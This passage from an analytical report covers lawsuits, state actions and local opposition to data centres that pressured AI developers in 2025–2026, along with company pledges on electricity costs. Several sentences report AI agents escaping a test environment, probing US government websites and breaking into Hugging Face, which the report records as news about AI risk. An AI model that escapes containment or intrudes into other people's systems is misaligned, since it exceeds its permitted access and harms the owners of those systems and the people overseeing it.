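Critics thought the officials had settled for too little. The foundation received a 26% stake, roughly, which was then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rose steeply. Under the old structure, the non-profit would have received all profit above the investors' limits, and that right could have been worth far more than the shares if AI became as profitable as OpenAI hoped. Nearly all the company's directors also sat on the foundation's board, which was supposed to supervise the company.

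The concession is hard to place on the scale because it concerned who could stop a model rather than whether anyone would. The safety committee formally has a level 5 power. But the pressure very probably preserved the non-profit's formal control, because OpenAI had published a plan to end that control and then reversed the plan during talks with the officials.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owned a competing developer, sued to stop the restructuring. He argued that OpenAI had taken donations as a charity and then betrayed its purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's plans before a trial but offered to hold the trial early (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s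 lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

OpenAI had finished restructuring more than six months earlier. Musk had to prove a claim, whereas Jennings and Bonta could get concessions by delaying their agreement while OpenAI's funding deadline approached. Musk also had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI down, so OpenAI could dismiss his suit as an attack by a competitor, which it could not easily say about two state officials.

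### From child safety to a halt in training

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a suit much like those of the families, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. On 28 September he filed a motion that, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT. Because Altman had publicly called for a slowdown, Florida's lawyers wrote that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

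On 25 September, three days before Florida's filing, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. The pause could look like a response to the lawsuit because OpenAI confirmed it after the filing, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) mentions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the earlier one to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment.

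On the day of Florida's motion, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said its own researchers had raised concerns (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The pauses and the delay changed how fast OpenAI built and released models, so they belong at level 5. Florida's motion cannot have caused the pauses, and nothing suggests it caused the delay. The state's June suit was one of many pressures on the company, but it was mainly about ChatGPT's users, not agents that broke into other systems. OpenAI kept the right to decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume training.

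*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The reply was self-serving but reasonable, since a court order against OpenAI alone would have helped its competitors. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states used the same outside lawyers, that their suits shared long passages, and that many of the claims resembled those that Meta had settled with states in August. The states want penalties for harm to users and a court order forbidding OpenAI to develop self-improving models unless it can ensure that they follow human values. Nobody yet knows how to prove that, so the order could amount to an indefinite ban.

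### The suit to stop five developers

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together. The others were Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They asked a San Francisco court to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). (In September, chatbot subscribers had sued several of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.)

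The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under it, but they can ask for an order to end the practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
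- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them;
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to control.

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or comfort. Courts have used nuisance law against polluting factories for centuries and can sometimes act before the damage is complete.

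Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It then quotes chief executives' warnings about AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites a November securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it awkward for the companies to deny the risk, but a general warning about AI doesn't establish that a particular model violates a specific law.

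### Standing, remedy and free speech

The non-profits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 California's highest court ruled that an organisation qualifies if it spends money, beyond the cost of suing, to respond to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California Medical Association v. Aetna Healthcare of California Inc* (2023). The non-profits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. A child safety group can probably make that argument more easily than a group founded to campaign about AI, which might have spent the money in much the same way anyway.

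The remedy is a harder problem. A judge's order has to make clear what it forbids, but superintelligence has no settled definition, and AI already writes much of the code at these companies. A broad order would put a state judge in charge of technical decisions at five large companies for years. California courts can decline to apply the unfair competition law when a case would require them to do a regulator's job or settle complex economic policy, and the defendants will surely ask the court to do so here. The non-profits can answer that no regulator is doing the job. Even a complete victory would not stop developers outside the case, including those in China.

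The companies can also argue that an order against developing a model restricts speech. Judge Conway's ruling in Garcia's case left that question open, and it concerned a finished product rather than a ban on building one. One of the defendants, Musk's AI company, is already fighting a much milder rule on these grounds. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains that the company sued over a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The trial court refused to suspend the law, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says the appeal could affect disclosure rules across the country.

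The claim about hacking is probably the strongest, because breaking into a computer is plainly conduct, has identifiable victims and is already illegal. But it supports only a narrow remedy, since a judge who accepted it could order better containment of agents without stopping anyone from training a more capable model.

The day after the suit began, no company had filed a response and no judge had ruled. No decision had been reported by early December.

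### Why the cheap remedies came first

A company facing a lawsuit can compare what it expects to lose by fighting with what it would lose by giving way. In a simplified version of the formula from the first section, it concedes early if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of losing in court, L is what it would then lose, and C is the cost of conceding now. Suppose a chatbot company could lose $100 million to bereaved families and could add parental controls for $5 million (both figures are invented). It should add them if it sees more than a 5% chance of losing. The controls would not end a suit over a past death, but they could prevent the next death and make the company look less careless to jurors and regulators.

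In a suit to stop development, losing (L) and conceding (C) cost a company nearly the same, because either way it has to stop. If stopping would cost $100 billion and the company has a 20% chance of losing, its expected loss from fighting is $20 billion, while conceding would cost the full $100 billion. The company therefore has good reason to fight to the end, unless it can settle by agreeing to something smaller, such as outside testing.

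The families' claims were also easier to prove and report because they had named victims. Setzer and Raine left records of their conversations, and their parents could describe the loss to a judge, a reporter or a senator. The non-profits have real incidents to cite, but their largest claim concerns a catastrophe that has not happened. A business whose servers an AI agent had broken into would have clearer standing than the non-profits, but it would also be more likely to accept compensation and better containment, which would leave the developer free to train its next model.

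## Local opposition to data centres, 2023–2026

By late 2026, American towns and counties had stopped dozens of data centres, while the courts had not stopped any AI model. A council can refuse a project in one evening, and its members have to face local voters at the next election.

### The steps to approval

A data centre needs several kinds of permission. The order varies from place to place, and developers usually work on several at once.

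| Step | Who decides | How opponents can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The landowner, who often sells an option (a right to buy later) to a shell company | Rarely, because few people know about the project yet |
| Zoning | A planning commission advises, then an elected council or county board votes | Public hearings, a refusal, a moratorium or a change to the zoning code |
| Grid connection | The utility, under state regulators | Objections to new power lines and to who pays for them |
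| Air and water permits | Environmental agencies and the local water supplier | Public comments, health studies and appeals |
| Tax terms | Local councils and state legislatures | A vote against the tax break |

Opponents usually have the best chance of success in zoning decisions, because elected officials vote on them in public. But if the zoning already allows data centres, a developer can often build "by right", meaning staff check the plans and nobody votes. Fortune (2026) found that some places had no zoning, while others were trying to write new rules while proposals were already under review.

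Most cancellations come during land purchase, zoning and planning, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). In the cases it described from early 2026, nobody had yet spent anything on buildings or equipment. A developer that withdraws at this stage loses little, as with Wal-Mart's store proposals, which cost $150,000 each.

### Balico's campus in Virginia

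The developer Balico wanted to build an $8.85 billion data centre campus in Pittsylvania County, a rural part of southern Virginia. The project got as far as the zoning vote before it was cancelled, according to *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a report for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct (Gutierrez, 2026).

Balico talked privately with the county's economic development staff for months before filing anything publicly. It planned to power the campus from its own 3,500-megawatt gas plant, which would have been the second largest in the country. The plan made Balico less dependent on the grid but gave opponents a health argument well before anyone had to rule on an air permit. Three days before the vote, an environmental law group released a Harvard study estimating that the plant would emit 326 tonnes of fine particles a year and cause $625 million in health costs over time.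 Residents repeatedly cited both figures.

On 15 April 2025 Balico asked to withdraw its application. The county's supervisors refused by 5 votes to 2, then rejected the rezoning by 6 to 1. Without the rezoning, the other permits and the tax terms no longer mattered.

The refusal to let Balico withdraw mattered because a developer that withdraws before a vote can usually reapply sooner than one whose proposal is denied. In September 2025 Google withdrew a $1 billion proposal in Franklin Township, Indiana, minutes before the council was due to decide. It could then reapply after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial.

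Approval is not always final. The board of aldermen in Peculiar, Missouri, unanimously approved a rezoning in April 2024, then removed data centres from the town's zoning code six months later. In Warrenton, Virginia, the council approved an Amazon data centre by 4 votes to 3 in February 2023. All four members who voted for it had lost their seats by the end of 2024, the new council reversed the decision, and a court ruled the permit illegal.

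Developers can try again after losing a vote. A company that failed to win enough council votes in San Marcos, Texas, in August 2025 returned with stricter promises on water. The council rejected the revised proposal by 5 to 2 in February 2026.

### Three trackers, three definitions

Most published figures on opposition come from three organisations that count different things.

Developers cancelled two data centre projects after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to a count by Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Of the 25, 21 came in the second half of the year.

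Data Center Watch's totals are much larger because they also include projects that opponents only delayed. Its *Data center opposition has consolidated* values the projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion, though the same page also gives $152 billion. The total covers at least 48 projects, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) added 75 projects for the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 for the second.

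Delays can make up most of the total value of projects reported as blocked or delayed. According to Exponent (2025), the tracker's first report found that opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Exponent adds that the tracker's funder, 10a Labs, does research for AI companies.

The third tracker, from Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), focuses on AI projects. It counted 16 that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives the value of all the projects Relae has recorded since 2024 as $271 million. This should be $271 billion, since *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's estimate for the third quarter alone as $64 billion.

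| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Cancelled | 2023 | 2 | |
| | | 2024 | 6 | |
| | | 2025 | 25 | |
| | | January–September 2026 | | $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| | | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| | | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | AI projects stopped | July–September 2025 | 7 | |
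| | | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

The $260 billion figure comes from Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of it fell in the third quarter, so Heatmap's figure for those three months is roughly twice Relae's. Relae's narrower definition probably explains part of the gap. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose what they would cost.

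For the first half of 2026, Heatmap's figures imply about $130 billion in cancellations, while Data Center Watch counted $198 billion in blocked or delayed projects. The two totals are compatible, since Data Center Watch's is higher partly because it includes delays. Adding its quarterly figures may also count a project twice if opponents delayed it in one quarter and blocked it in the next.

Smaller counts vary even more. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026 and described most of the others as delayed. An article in The Spectator (2026) counted more than 70 official rejections or restrictions in the first four months of the year, excluding projects that developers withdrew.

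The trackers all show opposition growing quickly from mid-2025 to early 2026. The number of opposition groups known to Data Center Watch rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It then barely changed, reaching 843 in the second quarter.

### How many would have failed anyway

Developers propose far more data centres than they build. Peter Freed, Meta's former head of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of the projects then under way to be completed. Heatmap found that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition were cancelled, and in October 2026 it put that year's share at about half. If Freed is even roughly right, many of the cancelled projects would have failed without any protest.

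A fair test would compare contested projects with similar uncontested ones over the same period, as the Wal-Mart data allowed. Data Center Watch itself warned in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* that blaming delays on opposition alone is too simple.

Formal decisions are better evidence than withdrawals because a council's vote shows who stopped the project. Of the 16 projects in Relae's collection for the third quarter of 2026, local governments refused seven and ruled out four by changing their zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. In Carbon Direct's earlier collection, withdrawals before a vote were about twice as common as refusals and zoning bans combined. The numbers are small, but local governments seem to have become more willing to reject projects themselves.

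A cancellation also stays in the count if the developer builds somewhere else. Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona, in April 2024 and then proposed another elsewhere in the Phoenix area. Carbon Direct recorded the withdrawal but not the new project. Daniel Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern University, says in the university's *The Rising Cost of Data Center Pushback* (2026) that developers who meet organised resistance relocate. Most cancellations are therefore level 2 on the concession scale, and the totals do not measure how much cancellations slowed AI development.

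### Who wins, and with what arguments

Gutierrez's report covers 46 AI data centre projects in 20 states that failed or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, with opposition as a main or substantial cause. It includes projects if the developer withdrew, officials refused permission, or a moratorium, court order or unresolved dispute held them up. Gutierrez then studied seven of the projects more closely, using a language model to help sort the arguments in nearly 500 documents.

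The seven campaigns used different tactics. Near Buckeye, planners from two neighbouring cities wrote formal objections, and the project never reached a public hearing. Monroe County, Georgia, had no formal campaign group, but several hundred people attended a meeting, and the county board voted 5–0 against the project. Water conservation groups in San Marcos commissioned evidence about the local aquifer. Opponents in Warrenton sued for public records and had the actor Robert Duvall testify.

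Secrecy was the main complaint in four of the seven cases. In Franklin Township, Google used a shell company to conceal its identity for nearly six months, until a reporter at the local public broadcaster identified it from public records. In Peculiar, the city and the developer had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a future user whose name residents didn't know. Suspicion of secrecy could be enough to cause anger. In Monroe County, people objected to a non-disclosure agreement that turned out to concern a different project and that the county had refused to sign.

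But Gutierrez chose the seven partly because their arguments differed, so they are a poor guide to which complaint is most common. In Heatmap's wider review of 2025, opponents mentioned water in more than 40% of contested projects, more often than electricity use or prices.

The report claims that disadvantaged communities rarely win. It compares the population within three miles of each site with the rest of the country, using a federal threshold that marks the top 20% of communities on each measure. Only four of the 46 areas passed the threshold for people of colour, and only two for low incomes. Pittsylvania County was an exception, with a median household income of about $54,000 near the site. The median across all 46 areas was about $82,000, slightly above the national figure of $77,000.

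If the sites were a random sample of communities, about nine of the 46 would pass each threshold. The expected number is actually lower, because the report uses the median of all neighbourhoods within three miles, which makes extreme results rarer. The claim also holds only for the most disadvantaged places. Thirteen of the 46 areas had above-average shares of both low-income residents and people of colour. The report's summary describes the winning communities as slightly whiter than average, but only 21 of the 46 had a smaller share of people of colour than the median community.

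The report also doesn't compare successful campaigns with projects that went ahead. Poorer communities might have opposed data centres and lost, never organised, or welcomed the jobs and tax revenue. They may well have fewer lawyers and less time for meetings, as the report suggests, but a list of successful campaigns can't show that this is the reason.

### State and local moratoria

A moratorium, a temporary halt on new permits or construction, lets a government stop many projects at once. In spring 2026 Maine's legislature voted to bar permits for large data centres until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) explains. Some reports nonetheless describe it as the first statewide ban.

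That summer, New York became the first state with a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres using at least 50 megawatts, roughly the demand of 50,000 homes. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of projects, although Heatmap had found no projects cancelled because of local opposition there in 2025.

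By late July at least 100 local governments had approved pauses of their own. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some acted before receiving any proposal. Harpersville, Alabama, imposed a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through the end of 2031 because its water supply was limited. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion project across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.

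These early bans matter because a developer refused by one town needs another place that will take the project. Each nearby ban makes moving harder, which lowers s, the avoidable share of the loss in the formula from the first section. But most of the bans are short, and a developer with other sites can wait for a ban to expire. Brookings argues that moratoria will not slow projects already under way and are useful mainly if officials use the time to collect information and write rules.

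A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go much further, pausing large AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The pause is meant to press for limits on the technology itself, which is close to a level 5 demand. The bill had won little support by July.

### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres during the midterm elections, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

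Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, including Piqua and Urbana, and four that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. Campaigners had proposed a statewide Ohio ban at the same threshold, but they needed 413,488 valid signatures to get it on the ballot (MultiState, 2026). Some of the Illinois measures were advisory, so officials do not have to follow the results.

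In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) reports that voters objected to higher electricity bills and wanted local control. Mahoney adds that Black environmental groups had been fighting over utility costs and pollution for years before the issue became popular.

A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 exaggerates how hostile the country is to data centres. But opposition is common elsewhere too. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of respondents opposed having a data centre built locally. In an October poll, 71% of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on new construction.

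A local vote against a data centre does not always stop it. Construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began within weeks of such a vote, Fortune reported in May. Developers have also started suing towns, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

### xAI in Memphis

Some developers avoid a local vote. In June 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a data centre in a disused appliance factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. The site was already industrial, so xAI did not need rezoning, and it had the computers running within months.

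The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in up to 35 gas turbines and ran them without an air permit, arguing that they were temporary. Brookings reports that people nearby already had an unusually high risk of cancer and feared that the turbines would make the air worse. A community group began measuring the pollution itself, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI.

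In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines with pollution controls. This was at most a level 2 concession, and the data centre had already been running for most of a year. xAI put turbines for its second Memphis data centre just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different agency issues permits.

South-west Memphis and the area around Balico's site are both poor, and residents of both objected to gas turbines. The main difference was that Balico could not build until elected supervisors voted in public, whereas xAI needed only a permit from health officials, who granted it long after the turbines started running.

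## What data centre opposition made developers do, 2025–2026

xAI avoided a public vote in Memphis, but few developers can do the same. From January 2026, the largest AI companies tried to make such votes easier to win, mainly by promising that their data centres would not raise residents' electricity bills.

### What the companies promised

| Date | Company | Promise | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | Microsoft | Pay rates that cover its electricity costs; replace more water than it uses; stop asking for lower local property taxes | 1 and 2 |
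| 20 January | OpenAI | Write a plan for each site; avoid raising local electricity prices | 1 and 2 |
| 11 February | Anthropic | Pay for grid upgrades and cover other price rises its data centres cause | 1 |
| 4 March | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Sign the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge | 1 and 2 |
| 2 October | Amazon | Stop signing secrecy agreements with government agencies | 2 |
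| November | Microsoft, Google | End or phase out such agreements | 2 |

The most detailed plan is Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover its electricity and the equipment that delivers it. It said that asking the public to share the cost would be "unfair and politically unrealistic". Some of what it described predated the plan, including a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and paying for power lines and substations, which Microsoft called one of its "existing practices".

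A week later OpenAI made a similar promise for Stargate, its $500 billion data centre programme, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check* (2026). The details differ by site. In Michigan the project would pay for new battery storage, and in Milam County, Texas, a partner planned to build most of the power supply (OpenAI, *Stargate Community*, 2026).

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills by requiring new power lines and, even where the lines already exist, by pushing up the price of electricity. In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic promised to pay for the lines, and to estimate and cover the effect on prices until new power plants were running. But where it leases space in existing data centres, it promised only to explore what it could do. This is a large exception, because Anthropic rents much of its compute.

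Plautz (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* that the White House was already discussing a similar agreement with other companies. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), seven companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the power they needed, to pay for new delivery equipment, and to pay for power reserved for them whether or not they used it. Without that last commitment, a utility's other customers could be left paying for a power plant that nobody needed if a data centre closed early.

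*Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had joined the pledge by July. The list on the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page has since passed 300 organisations, most of them utilities and electricity cooperatives, and does not include Anthropic.

### Which promises anyone can enforce

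The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, has no authority to enforce it, and state commissions do not have to adopt its terms. Nick Zenkin, an energy analyst, called the pledge "basically a big press event" in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*. It is also unclear whether the pledge covers data centres that companies had already built or begun.

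Some state rules are binding. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes one that Virginia's regulator adopted in November 2025 for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. These customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years and pay at least 85% of the contracted cost of delivering electricity and 60% of the cost of generating it, even if they use none.

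Ohio makes large customers reimburse the utility for everything it builds for them. Georgia's legislature considered protections for other customers but did not pass them. Virginia adopted its rule before Microsoft published its plan, so the rule did not result from the companies' promises.

Congress has moved towards a national standard, though a weak one. On 16 September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Portuondo and Davidson, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, 2026). The bill would only tell states to consider adopting federal standards (Roll Call, *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*, 2026). Even so, data centre companies had opposed late changes to it, Davidson reported in July (*Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). Analysts told Howland that the bill would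 mostly reinforce what states were already doing (*House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026).

A utility may not charge a company the full cost, even if the company wants to keep its promise. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that utilities are spreading billions of dollars in grid upgrade costs for data centres across all their customers. The utilities justify this with a 1994 FERC policy that stops them from charging a customer twice for the same power lines.

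Suppose a data centre's share of the existing network costs $30 million a year, and new lines built for it cost another $20 million (invented figures). Roughly, a utility can charge the data centre the higher of the two amounts, $30 million, and leave its customers as a whole to pay the other $20 million. Peskoe wants FERC to require utilities to charge the data centre the full $50 million, because it uses both the old network and the new lines.

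It is too early to say whether most of the promises have been kept. Microsoft aimed to put its plan into practice in the first half of 2026. In May, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (Microsoft, 2026) cited a water tower and aquifer storage that the company had helped to fund in West Des Moines, Iowa. Promises about bills are harder to check, because checking them requires an estimate of what households would have paid without the data centre.

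### Water, taxes and secrecy

Microsoft also promised to improve its "water-use intensity" by 40% by 2030. This is a measure of efficiency, so total use could still rise. If Microsoft tripled its computing and used 40% less water per unit, it would use 1.8 times as much water as before (3 × 0.6). It also made two stricter promises, to return more water to each local district than it took and to publish water use for every American region where it has data centres. Its newest design recirculates cooling liquid and needs no drinking water for cooling.

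Its tax promise covers local property taxes but not state sales taxes, and sales tax exemptions can be very valuable. Klaus and MacCarthy report that Pennsylvania's exemption for data centres could cost the state more than $517 million a year by 2030–31. The governor wants to limit the exemption to projects that meet new power and environmental standards.

Secrecy agreements angered residents in several of the disputes Gutierrez studied. Amazon's 2023 agreement with Pima County, Arizona, barred the county from revealing even that the two were in talks, unless Amazon consented or public-records law required disclosure. When Amazon stopped using such agreements in October 2026, it did not say whether it had released the agencies that had already signed them (Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026)).

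In November, WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) reported that the three companies had promised more openness after the Atlanta station uncovered nondisclosure agreements in Georgia. Google's agreement with one water authority had pages of redactions. The companies pledged to end or phase out nondisclosure agreements with local governments, according to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026). The station's reporting may have prompted Google and Microsoft to change their policies, but Amazon had announced its change about six weeks earlier.

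Developers can also sign non-disclosure agreements with state agencies. Kertscher (2026), in *Use of NDAs for Wisconsin data centers wider than previously known*, found five at Wisconsin's economic development agency, three of them for projects with no known local agreement. If companies do give up secrecy, that may be their most useful concession to opponents, who would have more time to organise before a vote.

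### Why companies could afford to give way

Opposition very probably caused the electricity promises, partly by worrying politicians. Klaus and MacCarthy recall that a year earlier, advocates for data centres were still saying the centres would lower electricity rates. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) described Microsoft's plan as an attempt to head off customers' anger. President Trump was also demanding that technology companies "pay their own way", according to Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers*. His party faced midterm elections in November.

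The concession was also cheap. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If the concession added $20 (an invented figure) to the price of each megawatt-hour, the extra cost would be about $175 million a year. OpenAI's target of 10 gigawatts and Stargate's $500 billion budget imply a budget of about $50 billion per gigawatt. The extra cost would be about 0.35% of that each year, and a delay of a few months could easily cost a developer more.

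The promises did not visibly calm the opposition. In Marquette University polling, the share of Wisconsin voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55% to 70% in the six months to February 2026. That polling came too early to test the White House pledge, but voters still rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that November. One reason may be that companies had concentrated on utility bills and energy costs, which only 15% of opponents mentioned, according to Gallup, while 50% mentioned the effect on resources.

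### Cancelled, built and planned gigawatts

None of these promises limits what companies can build inside a data centre, so opposition could slow AI only by reducing the supply of compute. In 2025, developers cancelled about 4.7 gigawatts of projects after local opposition, according to Heatmap. The research firm Sightline Climate found that nearly six gigawatts of new data centres opened the same year, a record according to Axios.

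This does not mean that opposition cut growth nearly in half. The cancelled projects would mostly have opened in later years, and many would have failed or moved anyway. The lost capacity is roughly

lost capacity = G × p × (1 − m)

where G is the cancelled capacity, p is the share that developers would have built without opposition, and m is the share of that capacity they build elsewhere instead. If only 10% of the 4.7 gigawatts would have been built, as the former Meta executive Peter Freed's estimate suggests, and none moved, the loss is 0.47 gigawatts. If half would have been built but half of that moved, it is about 1.2 gigawatts. These losses equal 8% and 20% of one year's additions, but they would fall over several years.

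The 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 are a tiny fraction of what developers say they plan. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts requests for large grid connections in the United States at more than 1,000 gigawatts, most of them highly speculative. OpenAI's target for 2029 is a more realistic comparison, and the 2025 cancellations equal nearly half of it.

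Heatmap's figure of $260 billion for cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 is much harder to convert into gigawatts. It would be about five gigawatts at Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt, but about 100 at the rate for Balico's rejected campus in Virginia, which would have cost about $2.5 billion per gigawatt of its planned power plant. Some published costs presumably include the chips, while others cover only land, buildings and power.

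### What holds up construction

Sightline warned in early 2026 that as many as half of the data centres due that year could be late. Five gigawatts of capacity were under construction, but up to 11 more showed no sign of construction. Axios presents these figures as worldwide, while Knuhtsen and colleagues treat them as covering only the United States. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as opposition, so its estimate does not isolate the effect of opposition.

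Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks construction with permits and satellite images, think the estimate is badly wrong. They say that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than five gigawatts, and that many of the projects Sightline called late had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centres that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for space that others build and rent out.

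SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and outsiders cannot check most of its data. Still, its second objection is convincing because a typical data centre takes a year or more to build. Sightline acknowledged that the missing capacity could still open on time if construction sped up dramatically.

Many delays have little to do with local opposition. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to finish its first 50-megawatt building for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took 10 or 11 months because some supplies were late and the equipment took longer to install than expected. Grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and some transformer parts take three to five years to obtain. Microsoft cited an industry estimate that American construction was short of 439,000 workers.

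The clearest case of opposition slowing a frontier developer is Project Jupiter, a campus planned for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle and the builder STACK Infrastructure wanted to power it with two gas plants. Under their plan, each plant would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the limit above which stricter rules apply, but state officials calculated that one could emit 521 tons and the other 388. The officials received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing.

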